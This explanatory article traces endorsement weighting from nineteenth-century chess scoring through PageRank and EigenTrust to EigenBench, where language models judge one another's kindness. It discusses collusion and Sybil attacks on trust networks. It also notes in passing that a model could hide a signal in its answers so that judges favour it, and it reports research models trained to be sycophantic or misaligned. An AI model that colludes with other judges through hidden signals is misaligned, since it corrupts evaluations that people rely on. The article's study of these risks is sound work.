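# Weighting evaluators by the endorsement of their peers, and guarding the result against collusion

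## The problem of combining judges without an answer key

Endorsement weighting combines the judgements of many evaluators. An evaluator counts for more when other evaluators endorse it, and for more still when those endorsers are themselves well endorsed. The evaluators can be people, scientific journals, web pages or AI models. The idea goes back to a nineteenth-century argument about chess prizes, and Google's early search engine used a version of it. More recently, researchers have used it to score AI systems on qualities for which nobody has the correct scores.

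Kindness is one such quality. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models (the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) answer questions from the forum Reddit and then judge one another's answers. Each judge saw a question, two anonymous answers and a list of criteria. One criterion favoured the answer that seemed "motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". The judge then picked the better answer or declared a tie, which is called a pairwise comparison. A model that compares or rates answers in this way is called a language-model judge. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer shows care or only performs it, so there is no answer key for marking the judges.

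### What a plain average loses

A natural starting point is equal weighting, which averages the verdicts and counts every judge the same. It requires no opinion about who judges well, so it can be used when there is no way to test the judges. Mistakes that judges make independently tend to cancel out as the number of judges grows. Equal weighting also limits any one judge's influence. With ten judges and a scale from 1 to 10, a judge who switches from the lowest rating to the highest moves the average by 0.9 points.

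Equal weighting ignores differences between judges, which can be large. Chang and colleagues measured one such difference, position bias, by showing five models each pair of answers in both orders. When the models had not first written a separate reflection on each answer, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40 per cent of the pairs, and GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever came first in 42 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second answer in 7 per cent and the first in 14 per cent. A plain average gives full weight to these verdicts, even though a verdict that depends on position carries no information about the answers.

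Swapping the order easily exposes that fault, and Chang and colleagues treat the resulting contradictory verdicts as ties. Poor judgement is harder to catch, because a judge that reliably mistakes flattery for kindness will pass every test of consistency.

Judges may also be dishonest. Some may form a colluding group, whose members favour one another regardless of merit. Under equal weighting, three colluders among ten judges supply three tenths of every score, which may be tolerable, but not when one party can run many accounts or models and present them as independent evaluators. Computer scientists call these fake identities Sybils. Someone who adds ten Sybils to a panel of ten honest judges controls half the result, so capping each judge's influence no longer protects the panel.

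A weighted average could, in principle, count good judges more than bad ones. It multiplies each evaluator's rating by a weight and adds up the products, with the weights summing to 1. The weights could be set from each judge's record if there were an answer key, but without one they have to come from the judgements themselves. One option is agreement weighting, which gives more weight to evaluators whose judgements fit those of the rest. Endorsement weighting instead bases the weights on whom the evaluators endorse.

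### A circular definition with one solution

The proposal is that credible judges are the ones whom credible judges endorse. This definition is circular, but it can still determine how much weight each judge gets. It sets a condition that all the weights must meet at once, and in many cases only one set of weights meets it. Similarly, if one number is twice another, and the smaller is three less than the larger, each number depends on the other, but only 6 and 3 fit both statements.

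Take three evaluators, each with one unit of endorsement to give away. Ann splits hers evenly between Ben and Cora, Ben gives all of his to Cora, and Cora gives all of hers to Ann. The endorsement matrix, C, records this, with one row for each giver:

| | to Ann | to Ben | to Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| from Ann | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from Cora | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each evaluator's credibility weight must equal the sum of the endorsements they receive, each multiplied by the endorser's own weight. With the weights written as t, this is t = tC. So Ann's weight equals Cora's, Ben's is half of Ann's, and Cora's is half of Ann's plus all of Ben's. If the weights also sum to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for Ann, 0.2 for Ben and 0.4 for Cora. Sinn and Ziegler (2022) recount in *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank* that Lawrence Page used the same arrangement, with web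 pages in place of people, in his patent application for Google's ranking method.

One can reach the same numbers without solving equations by giving everybody a weight of one third, letting each person pass that weight on according to the table, and repeating with the new weights. The first round yields 0.33 for Ann, 0.17 for Ben and 0.50 for Cora, the same as equal weighting. Later rounds correct these weights. Ann rises because her only endorser is Cora, who has a high weight, and Cora falls because part of her support comes from Ben, whom hardly anyone endorses. After five rounds, every weight is within 0.03 of its final value.

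The definition may have more than one solution. Suppose four evaluators form two pairs, and the members of each pair endorse only each other. Any division of weight between the pairs then satisfies the definition, because the table contains no information about which pair deserves more. According to *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010), the solution is unique when chains of endorsement lead from every member of the network to every other.

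In the kindness case, the models endorse each other's answers, and the method uses those endorsements to set each model's weight as a judge. This also assumes that a model that behaves more kindly is a better judge of kindness, which algebra can't check. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They think it is probably true for kindness but less likely for plainspokenness, since a plainspoken model may not be especially good at recognizing plain speech in others.

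### Where the idea comes from

Nineteenth-century chess tournaments awarded one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Some players complained that a win over a weak opponent earned as much as a win over a strong one. In 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed giving each player a new score equal to the sum of the scores of the opponents he beat plus half the scores of those he drew with, then repeating the process with the new scores (Vigna 2009, *Spectral Ranking*).

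In 1895, Edmund Landau noticed that the ranking depended on when one stopped rescoring. Maurice Kendall later gave an example with six players in which the one in last place on points climbs to third after two further rounds of rescoring, because he beat the eventual winner. Landau proposed looking for scores whose proportions would not change with another round. Sinn and Ziegler stress that nobody can work out such a score for one player from that player's games alone; the scores of the whole tournament must be calculated together.

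In 1914 Landau returned to the subject with a new theorem by Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius, which ensures that a table of non-negative numbers has non-negative scores of this kind. He also argued against using his own method to award prizes. Suppose three players meet and the first beats both of the others. If the second and third draw, each receives a sixth of the prize money. If the second beats the third, both receive nothing, so the second player does better by not winning. Landau's example shows that scores that depend on one another can reward unintended behaviour even when nobody colludes.

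Social scientists came to the idea separately. In 1949 John Seeley argued that it matters who likes you and how many people like them. He scaled each person's choices to sum to 1, which gives the equation t = tC, where t is the vector of popularity scores and C is the matrix of scaled choices. In 1953 Leo Katz counted chains of endorsement and gave longer chains less weight. In 1965 Charles Hubbell added a share of status that comes from outside the network. Network researchers call such scores centrality measures. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin applied the principle to scientific journals, treating a journal as influential if other influential journals cite it. Vigna found that many of these writers did not know of their predecessors and had rediscovered much of the earlier work.

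The web made the idea famous. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (early versions 1997 and 1998), Kleinberg began from the failure of simple link counts. For the query "java", the pages with the most incoming links included two good sites on the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon Books. He instead gave each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub. A good authority is a page that many good hubs link to, and a good hub is a page that links to many good authorities. This separates being worth reading from being good at recommending, which the kindness method combines in one score. Kleinberg also noticed that many pages of a single site might point to one page, which he called a type of "collusion". He suggested counting only about four to eight such links per site, though he did not apply the limit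 in his experiments.

*The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented Google, then a prototype that covered at least 24 million pages. Its PageRank method went back to a single score, which treats a page as important if important pages link to it. Page knew about the work on journals, since he cited Pinski and Narin in his patent application, according to *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013). In 2003 Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina applied the approach to file-sharing networks with EigenTrust, an algorithm for deciding which computers to trust.

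In June 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson extended this approach from web pages to moral character in a blog post, *Eigenmorality*. He defined a moral person as someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone starts with equal moral credit, and a person then gains credit by cooperating with others, in proportion to the credit those others already have. Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on computer programs playing a repeated game in which each program chose every turn whether to cooperate with its partner or defect.

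The result depended on the scale used to score cooperation. When scores ran from 0 to 1, the program that always cooperated necessarily came first. When they ran from −1 to 1, so that defecting against wrongdoers could earn credit, the same program fell below the median, and a program that retaliates only after two defections came first. Someone has to choose the scale, and Aaronson accepts that this choice is itself a moral judgement. He also extended the definition from morality to knowledge, where a trustworthy source is one that many trustworthy sources consider trustworthy. Chang and colleagues name his post as the inspiration for their method.

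### Settling, accuracy and manipulation

Whether the iteration settles depends only on the endorsement matrix and the starting weights, not on whether anyone in the network judges well. In each of the two closed pairs, the weights stay the same if both members start with equal weight. Otherwise, the two members swap weights every round and the iteration never settles.

An iteration can settle quickly and firmly on inaccurate weights, for instance when most of the judges have bad judgement and endorse one another. Evidence that the weights are accurate has to come from outside the network, from human raters or from problems with known answers.

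A method that is accurate among honest evaluators may still fail once some of them try to manipulate it. Aaronson discussed a reader's point that people had reasons to link to web pages before any search engine counted the links, so the links carried real information. But if a trust network exists only to produce a decision, participants can choose the outcome first and then claim to trust whichever experts favour it. Another reader imagined programmers launching endless nonsense websites that all cite one another. This reader argued that the ranking would favour the fake web over the real one once the fake web was larger, unless human judgement fixed some of the authority in advance.

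## How endorsements become weights

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed EigenTrust for networks in which people download files directly from one another's computers, or peers. No central operator checked the files, and some peers answered almost any request with a fake. EigenTrust turns the raw ratings that peers give after each download into one credibility weight per peer, so downloaders can favour peers with high weights.

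### From ratings to shares

Peer i scores each download from peer j as +1 if it was satisfactory and −1 if it was not, for example because the file was fake or the transfer was interrupted. The sum of these scores is the local rating, s_ij. Suppose evaluator A has had eight good downloads and two bad ones from B, five good and one bad from C, one good and nine bad from D, and none from E. A's local ratings are then 6 for B, 4 for C, −8 for D and 0 for E.

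The next step turns the ratings into shares of one unit of endorsement:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Negative ratings count as zero in both the numerator and the denominator, which is the sum of all of i's ratings. A's positive ratings add up to 10, so A gives 0.6 to B, 0.4 to C, and nothing to D or E. These shares form A's row of the endorsement matrix.

Dividing by the total, or normalising, stops evaluators from gaining influence by reporting larger numbers. Without it, two dishonest peers could each claim a million satisfactory downloads from the other and outweigh every honest rating. Normalising also keeps the total weight at 1, because every row sums to 1 and evaluators pass on as much weight as they hold. The weights therefore don't need rescaling between rounds, which Kamvar and colleagues say would be impractical in a large network.

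The formula also discards information. A gives zero both to D, who sent nine bad files, and to E, a stranger, because an evaluator has no way to register distrust. The shares are also relative. Ratings of 3 and 2 would have produced the same row as 6 and 4, so the row does not show whether B and C are excellent or barely acceptable. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged both drawbacks. They chose the formula because it makes rescaling unnecessary and lets them interpret the weights as probabilities, and they still report good results.

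Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, constructed two marketplaces to show how much information the formula can lose. In each, Alice has rated three sellers 1,000 times apiece. In the first, Bob has one positive rating and Charlie has nine, with all their other ratings neutral, while David has 900 negative ratings and no positive ones. In the second, Bob has 100 positive ratings, Charlie has 900, and David has 200 positive and 200 negative. The formula gives Alice the same row of weights in both: 0.1 for Bob, 0.9 for Charlie and 0 for David. A ranking is enough for a search engine, which only has to list pages in order, but a buyer also needs to know whether the best seller is honest. Simone and colleagues therefore propose a scale from 0 to 1 on which one half is neutral, so that a bad record is distinct from an empty one.

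Adding up shares also rewards having many raters. *Absolute Trust* (Awasthi and Singh, 2016) gives an example in which one peer has two ratings of 0.6 and another has four ratings, none above 0.4. Of the five peers in the example, EigenTrust ranks the one with four ratings first and the one with two ratings last. Awasthi and Singh instead take a weighted average of the ratings each peer has received, then adjust it for the raters' standing.

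The formula would divide zero by zero for an evaluator who has given no positive ratings, so EigenTrust gives that evaluator's whole unit to the anchors, the evaluators whom the designers trust in advance. PageRank has the same problem with web pages that contain no links, and the usual remedy is to spread each such page's unit equally over all pages. *Deeper Inside PageRank* (Langville and Meyer, 2004) reports that pages without links can make up 80 per cent of a collection.

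### Asking the endorsers

A's row contains only A's own experience. To learn about peers it has never dealt with, A can ask the peers it endorses and weight each answer by its endorsement of the peer who gave it. A's second-hand trust in peer k is then the sum, over every peer j, of c_Aj × c_jk. B's opinions count for 60 per cent of the result and C's for 40 per cent. A can then ask the peers whom those peers endorse, which means multiplying by the endorsement matrix again.

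If the numbers converge over repeated rounds of asking, they usually converge to the same values whichever evaluator starts the inquiry. These values are the credibility weights. Another round leaves them unchanged, so they satisfy t = tC, the equation from the chess and web rankings. For evaluator j, this means t_j = Σ_i t_i c_ij.

This procedure trusts the ratings of peers that supply good files. Kamvar and colleagues argue that peers who are honest about their files are also likely to be honest in their ratings. Awasthi and Singh report that many researchers disagree, and they defend the assumption only where peers do not compete. A peer that competes with others may supply perfect files and still have a reason to withhold credit from its rivals.

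### Five judges

Let A's row stand as above and add rows for the other four evaluators, who now act as judges of one another:

| | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| from B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| from C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone starts with a weight of 0.2 and passes it on according to the table, so the first round again gives the result of equal weighting.

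| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Round 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.256 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.298 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |

After the first round, D is ahead of C because E gives D a full unit of endorsement, while A and B give C 0.4 each. But nobody endorses E, so its weight falls to zero in the same round. E then has nothing to pass on in the second round, and D's weight drops to zero too. C's weight rises in the second round because the weights of A and B each rose from 0.2 to 0.32 in the first.

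In the limit, A and B have equal weights, and judge C receives 0.4 of each of their weights, so C's weight is 0.8 times A's. The three weights sum to 1, so A's weight is 1/2.8, or about 0.357.

The starting point makes no difference here. E starts by giving all its weight to D, the only judge it endorsed. D's endorsements then split that weight equally between A and B. In the next two steps, the weights of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, then 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. They converge to the same limit, in which D has no weight.

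Whether this improves on the plain average depends on E. The iteration gives no weight to a judge whom nobody endorses. If E is careless or dishonest, dropping its verdict on D improves the result. If E is an excellent judge who arrived too recently for anyone to have rated it, the iteration discards the best-informed judgments in the table.

### A walk through the endorsements

The weights can also be interpreted as probabilities, an idea Kamvar and colleagues adapted from PageRank. In this interpretation, someone walks from judge to judge in search of reputable ones, picking each next judge at random with the current judge's endorsements as the probabilities. From A, the walker goes to B six times in ten and to judge C four times in ten.

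A judge's credibility weight is the long-run share of time the walker spends at that judge, which equals the share of steps on which the walker arrives there. That share is the sum, over the judge's endorsers, of the share of time spent at each endorser multiplied by the chance of stepping from that endorser to the judge. This is again t = tC.

A walker who starts at E must go to D, then to A or B. No endorsement leads back to D or E, so the walker then stays among A, B and C. Over 1,000 steps, the walker spends about 357 at A, 357 at B and 286 at C. The one visit to D does not affect the long-run shares.

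### When the weights exist and when they settle

The equation t = tC has at least one solution with non-negative weights when the entries of C are non-negative and each row sums to 1. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Landau used for his chess scores. If C is irreducible, meaning that chains of endorsement lead from every evaluator to every other, there is only one solution, and it gives every evaluator a positive weight.

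The five-judge matrix is not irreducible, since no chain of endorsements leads to E. It still has only one solution because it has only one closed group, A, B and C, whose members endorse nobody outside it. With two closed groups, the division of weight between them depends on where the iteration starts.

Repeated updating may never reach the solution, even when the solution is unique. Suppose two junior judges each endorse only a senior judge, who gives half a unit of endorsement to each junior. The matrix is irreducible, and its only solution gives the senior a weight of 1/2 and each junior 1/4. But if all three start at 1/3, the senior has 2/3 after one round and the juniors have 1/6 each. After the next round all three are back at 1/3, and the cycle repeats forever. A walker in this network is at the senior judge on every other step, so its long-run share of time there is still 1/2, even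 though the weights never converge.

The matrix must also be aperiodic, which rules out such cycles. This means that the numbers of steps in which a walker can return to the same evaluator have no common divisor larger than 1. Among the five judges, a walker can return to A in two steps through B, or in three through B and C. Since 2 and 3 have no common divisor larger than 1, the iteration settles. Langville and Meyer give a test, due to Frobenius, that covers both conditions. The matrix passes if, for some fixed number of steps, a walker can get from every evaluator to every other in exactly that many steps.

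Iteration can also concentrate nearly all the weight in a small part of the network. Suppose A moves a tenth of its endorsement from C to D, and D and E now endorse only each other. Weight can then pass from A to D but never return. A, B and C lose about half of their remaining weight every 19 rounds, until D and E hold nearly all of it because of that one small endorsement. Langville and Meyer describe the same problem in web ranking, where a set of pages with no links to the outside can absorb all the weight.

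### Restarts

EigenTrust deals with these failures by adding a restart:

t = (1 − a)tC + ap

In each round, the algorithm distributes a share a of the total weight by a fixed list p, which sums to 1, instead of by endorsements. This share is the restart probability, the chance at each step that the walker ignores the endorsements and jumps to an evaluator drawn from p. In EigenTrust, p divides the restarted weight equally among the anchors, whom Kamvar and colleagues included partly to defend against colluding groups.

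Expanding the equation shows where the weight comes from: t = a[p + (1 − a)pC + (1 − a)²pC² + …]. Each term follows the endorsements one step further from the list p. With a at 0.15, the list supplies 15 per cent of all weight directly, endorsements by the evaluators on it supply another 12.75 per cent, and longer chains supply progressively less. A walker takes about seven steps, on average, from one jump to the next.

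Kamvar and colleagues write that restarts guarantee that the iteration converges by making the matrix irreducible and aperiodic. This is correct if p gives some weight to everyone, but if p covers only a few anchors, the matrix may not be irreducible. For example, if A is the only anchor among the five judges, there is still no way to reach E. The iteration converges anyway, for a simpler reason.

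When any two sets of weights that each sum to 1 go through one round, the restart adds the same amounts to both, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The endorsements redistribute that difference, multiplied by 1 − a. Redistribution cannot enlarge it, since each row only divides up what it receives. Each round therefore reduces the gap between the two sets to at most 1 − a times its previous size. A round leaves a solution unchanged, so the gap between two different solutions could not shrink. There can therefore be only one solution, and the iteration approaches it from any start. Nussbaum (2003), in *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix*, traces results of this kind to an older formula by R. L. Dobrushin.

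A restart probability of 0.15, with the restarted weight shared equally, is enough to fix the problems in the examples above. The senior judge's weight now settles at about 0.49 instead of swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. In the network with the trap, D and E end up with half of the total weight instead of all of it, which is still a lot for two judges with one small outside endorsement.

### What sets the speed

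Each round of the iteration multiplies some patterns of error by a fixed number, called the pattern's eigenvalue. The correct weights have eigenvalue 1 because a round leaves them unchanged. The error that fades most slowly has the largest of the other eigenvalues, ignoring signs, and that eigenvalue determines how quickly the iteration converges.

In the five-judge example, the weight of judge C is 0.030 too low after the second round, 0.012 too high after the third and 0.005 too low after the fourth. This error has an eigenvalue of −0.4, so it changes sign and shrinks by 60 per cent each round. Starting with more weight on A than on B would add an error with an eigenvalue of −0.6, which shrinks more slowly.

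Eldén's *A Note on the Eigenvalues of the Google Matrix* (2003) proves that restarts multiply every eigenvalue except the leading one by 1 − a, so none of the others can exceed 1 − a in size. This limit does not depend on the number of evaluators, as *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) notes for web-sized networks. Google's founders reported using 0.85 for 1 − a, which PageRank researchers call the damping factor. At that value, Langville and Meyer estimate that it takes about 85 rounds to bring the change per round down to one part in a million, and about 114 to reach one part in a hundred million.

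Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust's weights stopped changing significantly in fewer than 10 rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. This is much faster than the general guarantee, which, with a restart probability of 0.15, would allow a fifth of the initial error to remain after 10 rounds. Weights can converge faster than guaranteed when endorsements are well mixed, but in a network of nearly separate groups they will converge at close to the guaranteed rate.

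The peers do the calculation by exchanging messages, so fewer rounds mean less traffic. To stop peers from inventing their own weights, EigenTrust has several other peers calculate each peer's weight and settles disagreements by majority vote.

A higher restart probability speeds up the calculation, but makes the weights depend less on the endorsements and more on the list p. At a = 1 the weights would equal p regardless of the endorsements. Langville and Meyer warn that slightly different settings can produce very different rankings, and *PureRank* (2025) still describes the choice as "delicate and debated". Someone who needs only the order of the evaluators can also stop the calculation early. Langville and Meyer cite experiments by Taher Haveliwala in which as few as 10 rounds gave a good approximation to the final order of web pages.

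### PageRank, hubs and authorities, and EigenTrust compared

PageRank and EigenTrust perform the same calculation on different data. In PageRank, a page usually divides its unit equally among the pages it links to, and the restarted weight goes to all pages equally. In EigenTrust, the shares depend on the ratings, and the restarted weight goes to the anchors.

Kleinberg's method of hubs and authorities gives each page two scores and updates them alternately. It sets a page's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of all pages that link to it, then sets its hub score to the sum of the authority scores of all pages it links to. It rescales the scores each time so that the squares of each kind sum to 1. Unlike PageRank, the method has no restarts, and pages do not divide their endorsement among their links. A hub with fifty links adds its full hub score to the authority score of each linked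 page, whereas PageRank would give each page a fiftieth.

The table shows the weights each rule gives the five judges. PageRank and Kleinberg's method use only whether one judge endorses another and ignore the size of the share. Rules with a restart probability set it to 0.15, and each row sums to 1 apart from rounding.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0 |
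| EigenTrust without restarts | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| EigenTrust, A as anchor | 0.423 | 0.323 | 0.254 | 0 | 0 |
| PageRank | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.056 | 0.030 |
| Authority score | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.219 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub score | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0 |

Making judge A the anchor raises A above B, although their endorsements are symmetric. PageRank gives D and E a little weight because its restarts reach everybody. It also puts C almost level with A and B because it doesn't account for A and B both preferring each other to C.

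The rules differ most in how they treat D. D has no authority, since its only endorser is E, but it shares the highest hub score with judge C because both endorse A and B. If the weights should reflect how well someone picks out good judges, D deserves some weight. EigenTrust gives it none, because it uses one number to measure both how much a judge deserves endorsement and how well it endorses others. But a hub score is easy to obtain, because anyone can copy the endorsements of a respected judge.

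All these rules take the endorsements as given, but in a working network the weights affect later endorsements. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers and let downloaders always choose the available peer with the highest weight. One peer gained more good ratings with every download, which brought it more downloads, until it was on course to handle nearly every request it could answer. A different peer dominated each time they ran the simulation. They then made the chance of choosing a peer proportional to its weight, and reserved a 10 per cent chance for peers with a weight of zero so that newcomers could earn their first ratings. With these changes, the busiest peer handled 8 per cent of requests.

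## How language models are scored by judging one another

EigenTrust starts from a record of good and bad downloads, but language models have no such record of one another. EigenBench creates one by having the models compare each other's answers. It takes a population of models, a set of questions or scenarios, and a short document, called a constitution, that describes the trait of interest. It returns a credibility weight for each model, which is also the model's score for the trait. Chang and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, with results for models released mostly in 2024 and 2025.

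### From a question to a verdict

A "model" in EigenBench is a language model plus an optional persona, a standing instruction to answer as, for example, a Taoist or a corporate assistant. The scenarios are mostly Reddit questions, such as "What's the purpose of life?" The answering models are not shown the constitution or told that their answers will be judged. The judges receive the answers anonymously, which makes favouritism harder, although a model could still hide a signal in its answers.

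Each comparison takes five requests. Two models answer the same question. A judge then reads each answer separately and writes a reflection on how well it fits the constitution. Finally, the judge sees both answers and both reflections and gives a verdict on each criterion in the constitution (the kindness constitution has eight). The published procedure draws the judge at random from the whole population, including the two models that wrote the answers.

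In an example from the conference talk by Chang and colleagues, two models answered the question of how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 gave a gentler, more reflective answer. Claude 4 Sonnet, as judge, preferred Grok 4's answer on the criterion of compassion and goodwill. It objected to DeepSeek v3's "cynical mockery" and gave Grok 4 credit for acknowledging human resilience.

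The written reflections reduce position bias. With them, Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 40 per cent of pairs to 26, and GPT 4.1 Nano's from 42 to 24. The models also less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But the verdicts on about a fifth of the pairs still depended on the order, so EigenBench needs its rule of turning contradictory verdicts into ties. If a judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, both verdicts stand.

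### From verdicts to endorsements

EigenBench converts these wins, losses and ties into endorsements with the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard statistical model of contests. It gives each contestant a strength and makes the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two strengths, with an extra term for ties. Judges can understand kindness differently, so in EigenBench each model has a separate strength in the eyes of each judge:

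s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j)

Here v_j is the disposition of model j, a list of numbers that describes its answers. The list u_i is the lens of judge i, which describes how much that judge cares about each number in the disposition. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives u_i · v_j. Each judge also has a tie propensity, λ_i. When judge i compares models j and k, the chances of a win for j, a win for k and a tie are in the proportions

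s_ij : s_ik : λ_i √(s_ij s_ik)

Suppose a judge's strengths for three models are 4 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, and its tie propensity is 1. When the judge compares A with B, preferences for A, preferences for B and ties occur in the ratio 4:1:2, so it prefers A in four of every seven comparisons, prefers B in one and declares a tie in two.

A computer searches for the lenses, dispositions and tie propensities that make the verdicts most probable. Chang and colleagues choose how many numbers each list contains by trying several lengths and keeping the one that best predicts verdicts they had set aside. With one number, all judges interpret the constitution in the same way and differ only in how strongly they hold their views. With as many numbers as there are judges, each judge can have its own independent ordering.

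The researchers illustrated the lenses by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and asking them to judge one another's kindness. The Martin Luther King persona ranked kindest, and Lenin and Nietzsche ranked least kind. The lenses ranged from Feynman and Lenin at one end to Pope Francis at the other, which they interpret as a range from secular to sacred ideas of kindness.

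The fitted strengths then give each judge's row of the endorsement matrix:

c_ij = [s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_k≠j √(s_ij s_ik)] / (the sum of the same expression over all models)

For the judge in the example, the expression is 6 for A and 2.5 each for B and C, so A receives about 55 per cent of the endorsement and the others 23 per cent each. If the judge never declared ties, A would receive 67 per cent. Frequent ties therefore spread a judge's endorsement more evenly across its row. This limits the harm done by a judge with strong position bias, because such a judge produces many ties. But the judge does not lose credibility weight for judging badly, because its weight depends only on how the judges rate its answers.

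Chang and colleagues explain the formula with a thought experiment about a rotating judgeship. The current judge poses a question, reads an answer from every model and chooses the model with the best answer as the next judge. A coin toss settles ties between two models, which is why the formula contains a half. The entry c_ij is the probability that judge i chooses model j. If the rotation continues indefinitely, each model's credibility weight is the share of time it spends as judge. This is the same walk through the endorsements as before, with a new rule for choosing the next step. In practice, judges compare only two answers at a time, and the probabilities are extrapolated from those comparisons.

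Since an exponential is never zero, every judge gives every model some endorsement, including itself. The matrix is therefore irreducible and aperiodic, and the iteration converges to a single set of weights without restarts or anchors. The last step puts the weights on a scale like that of chess ratings, known as Elo:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j)

A model with an equal share of the weight, 1/N for N models, scores 1500. Doubling its weight adds 120 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 400. The scale is relative, so if all the models were equally unkind, each would score 1500.

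### Scores for eight models

Chang and colleagues scored eight models from 2025 on constitutions for kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, the philosophy that all living things have inherent value. Each set of scores is based on about 30,000 comparisons across 1,000 scenarios.

| | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
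| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

The rankings differ enough to show that the judges were not simply rewarding the same well-written answers each time. Kimi K2 ranks first on deep ecology and last on conservatism, and Grok 4 does the reverse. The deep ecology scores are less certain because many of the Reddit questions have nothing to do with ecology and end in ties.

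The kindness scores, converted back into weights, range from 0.168 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Llama 4 Maverick; if all models were weighted equally, each would have 0.125. Gemini's verdicts on kindness therefore count about twice as much as Llama's.

The models' ratings of themselves differ from their peers' rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a 7 for kindness, but its peers ranked it sixth. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight, 6.13, but its peers ranked it third. The two measures sometimes agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 also gave themselves a 7, and their peers ranked them in the top two.

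Another experiment combined five language models with five personas and had all 25 combinations judge one another's kindness. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the weights and the language model for 21 per cent. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist when the prompt changes. The 79 per cent includes all variation between personas within a language model, so it also includes variation that arises because some personas suit one model better than another.

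These percentages depend heavily on the choice of models and prompts. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous manuscript that uses EigenBench, reports nearly the opposite split. It combined three versions of one small model, trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned (harmful to its users), with prompts for the same three traits. Training accounted for 78.5 per cent of the variance and the prompt for 21.5 per cent. The training of the five commercial assistants in the earlier experiment was presumably much more similar.

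### Detecting a trait that someone has trained in

A direct way to test a measure of character is to change a model's character on purpose. Chang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on a "loving" constitution and scored it on that constitution alongside the original model, the original prompted with the constitution, and three other small models. The original came last with 1426. The trained version scored 1573 and the prompted version 1579, both over 100 points above the other four models.

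All six models were also judges. The scores imply that the two loving versions together held about 52 per cent of the weight, so about half of the final judgement that models with the loving constitution are loving came from those models themselves. The change from the original is large, but a panel without loving models would have provided stronger evidence.

*Side Effects of Character Training* extends the test to 11 traits and adds three large commercial models to every panel, partly to ensure that each has some competent judges. Training raised the small model's score on the intended trait by 156 points on average. The gains ranged from 241 for sycophancy to 15 for goodness, which the original model may already have had to a high degree. Training on any other trait, including being loving, unintentionally lowered the goodness score. The sarcastic version also gained 140 points on misalignment,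 more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned.

### How stable are the scores?

Changing the wording of the constitution made little difference to the scores. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk. Across the five versions, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points, and no model appeared to gain when its own version was used. The test doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of principles, since all five versions used the same ones.

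The scenarios mattered more. Chang and colleagues repeated the kindness test for five models with two other collections, one of opening messages that people had written to a chatbot and one of moral dilemmas written by a language model. Grok 4 rose from 1468 on the Reddit questions to 1559 on the chatbot messages, moving from fourth place to second, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 1530 to 1460 and from second place to third. Grok 4's change of 91 points is large given that only 148 points separated the best and worst of the five on the Reddit questions, though the researchers call the scores relatively consistent. A kindness score therefore describes a model's behaviour on a particular kind of question.

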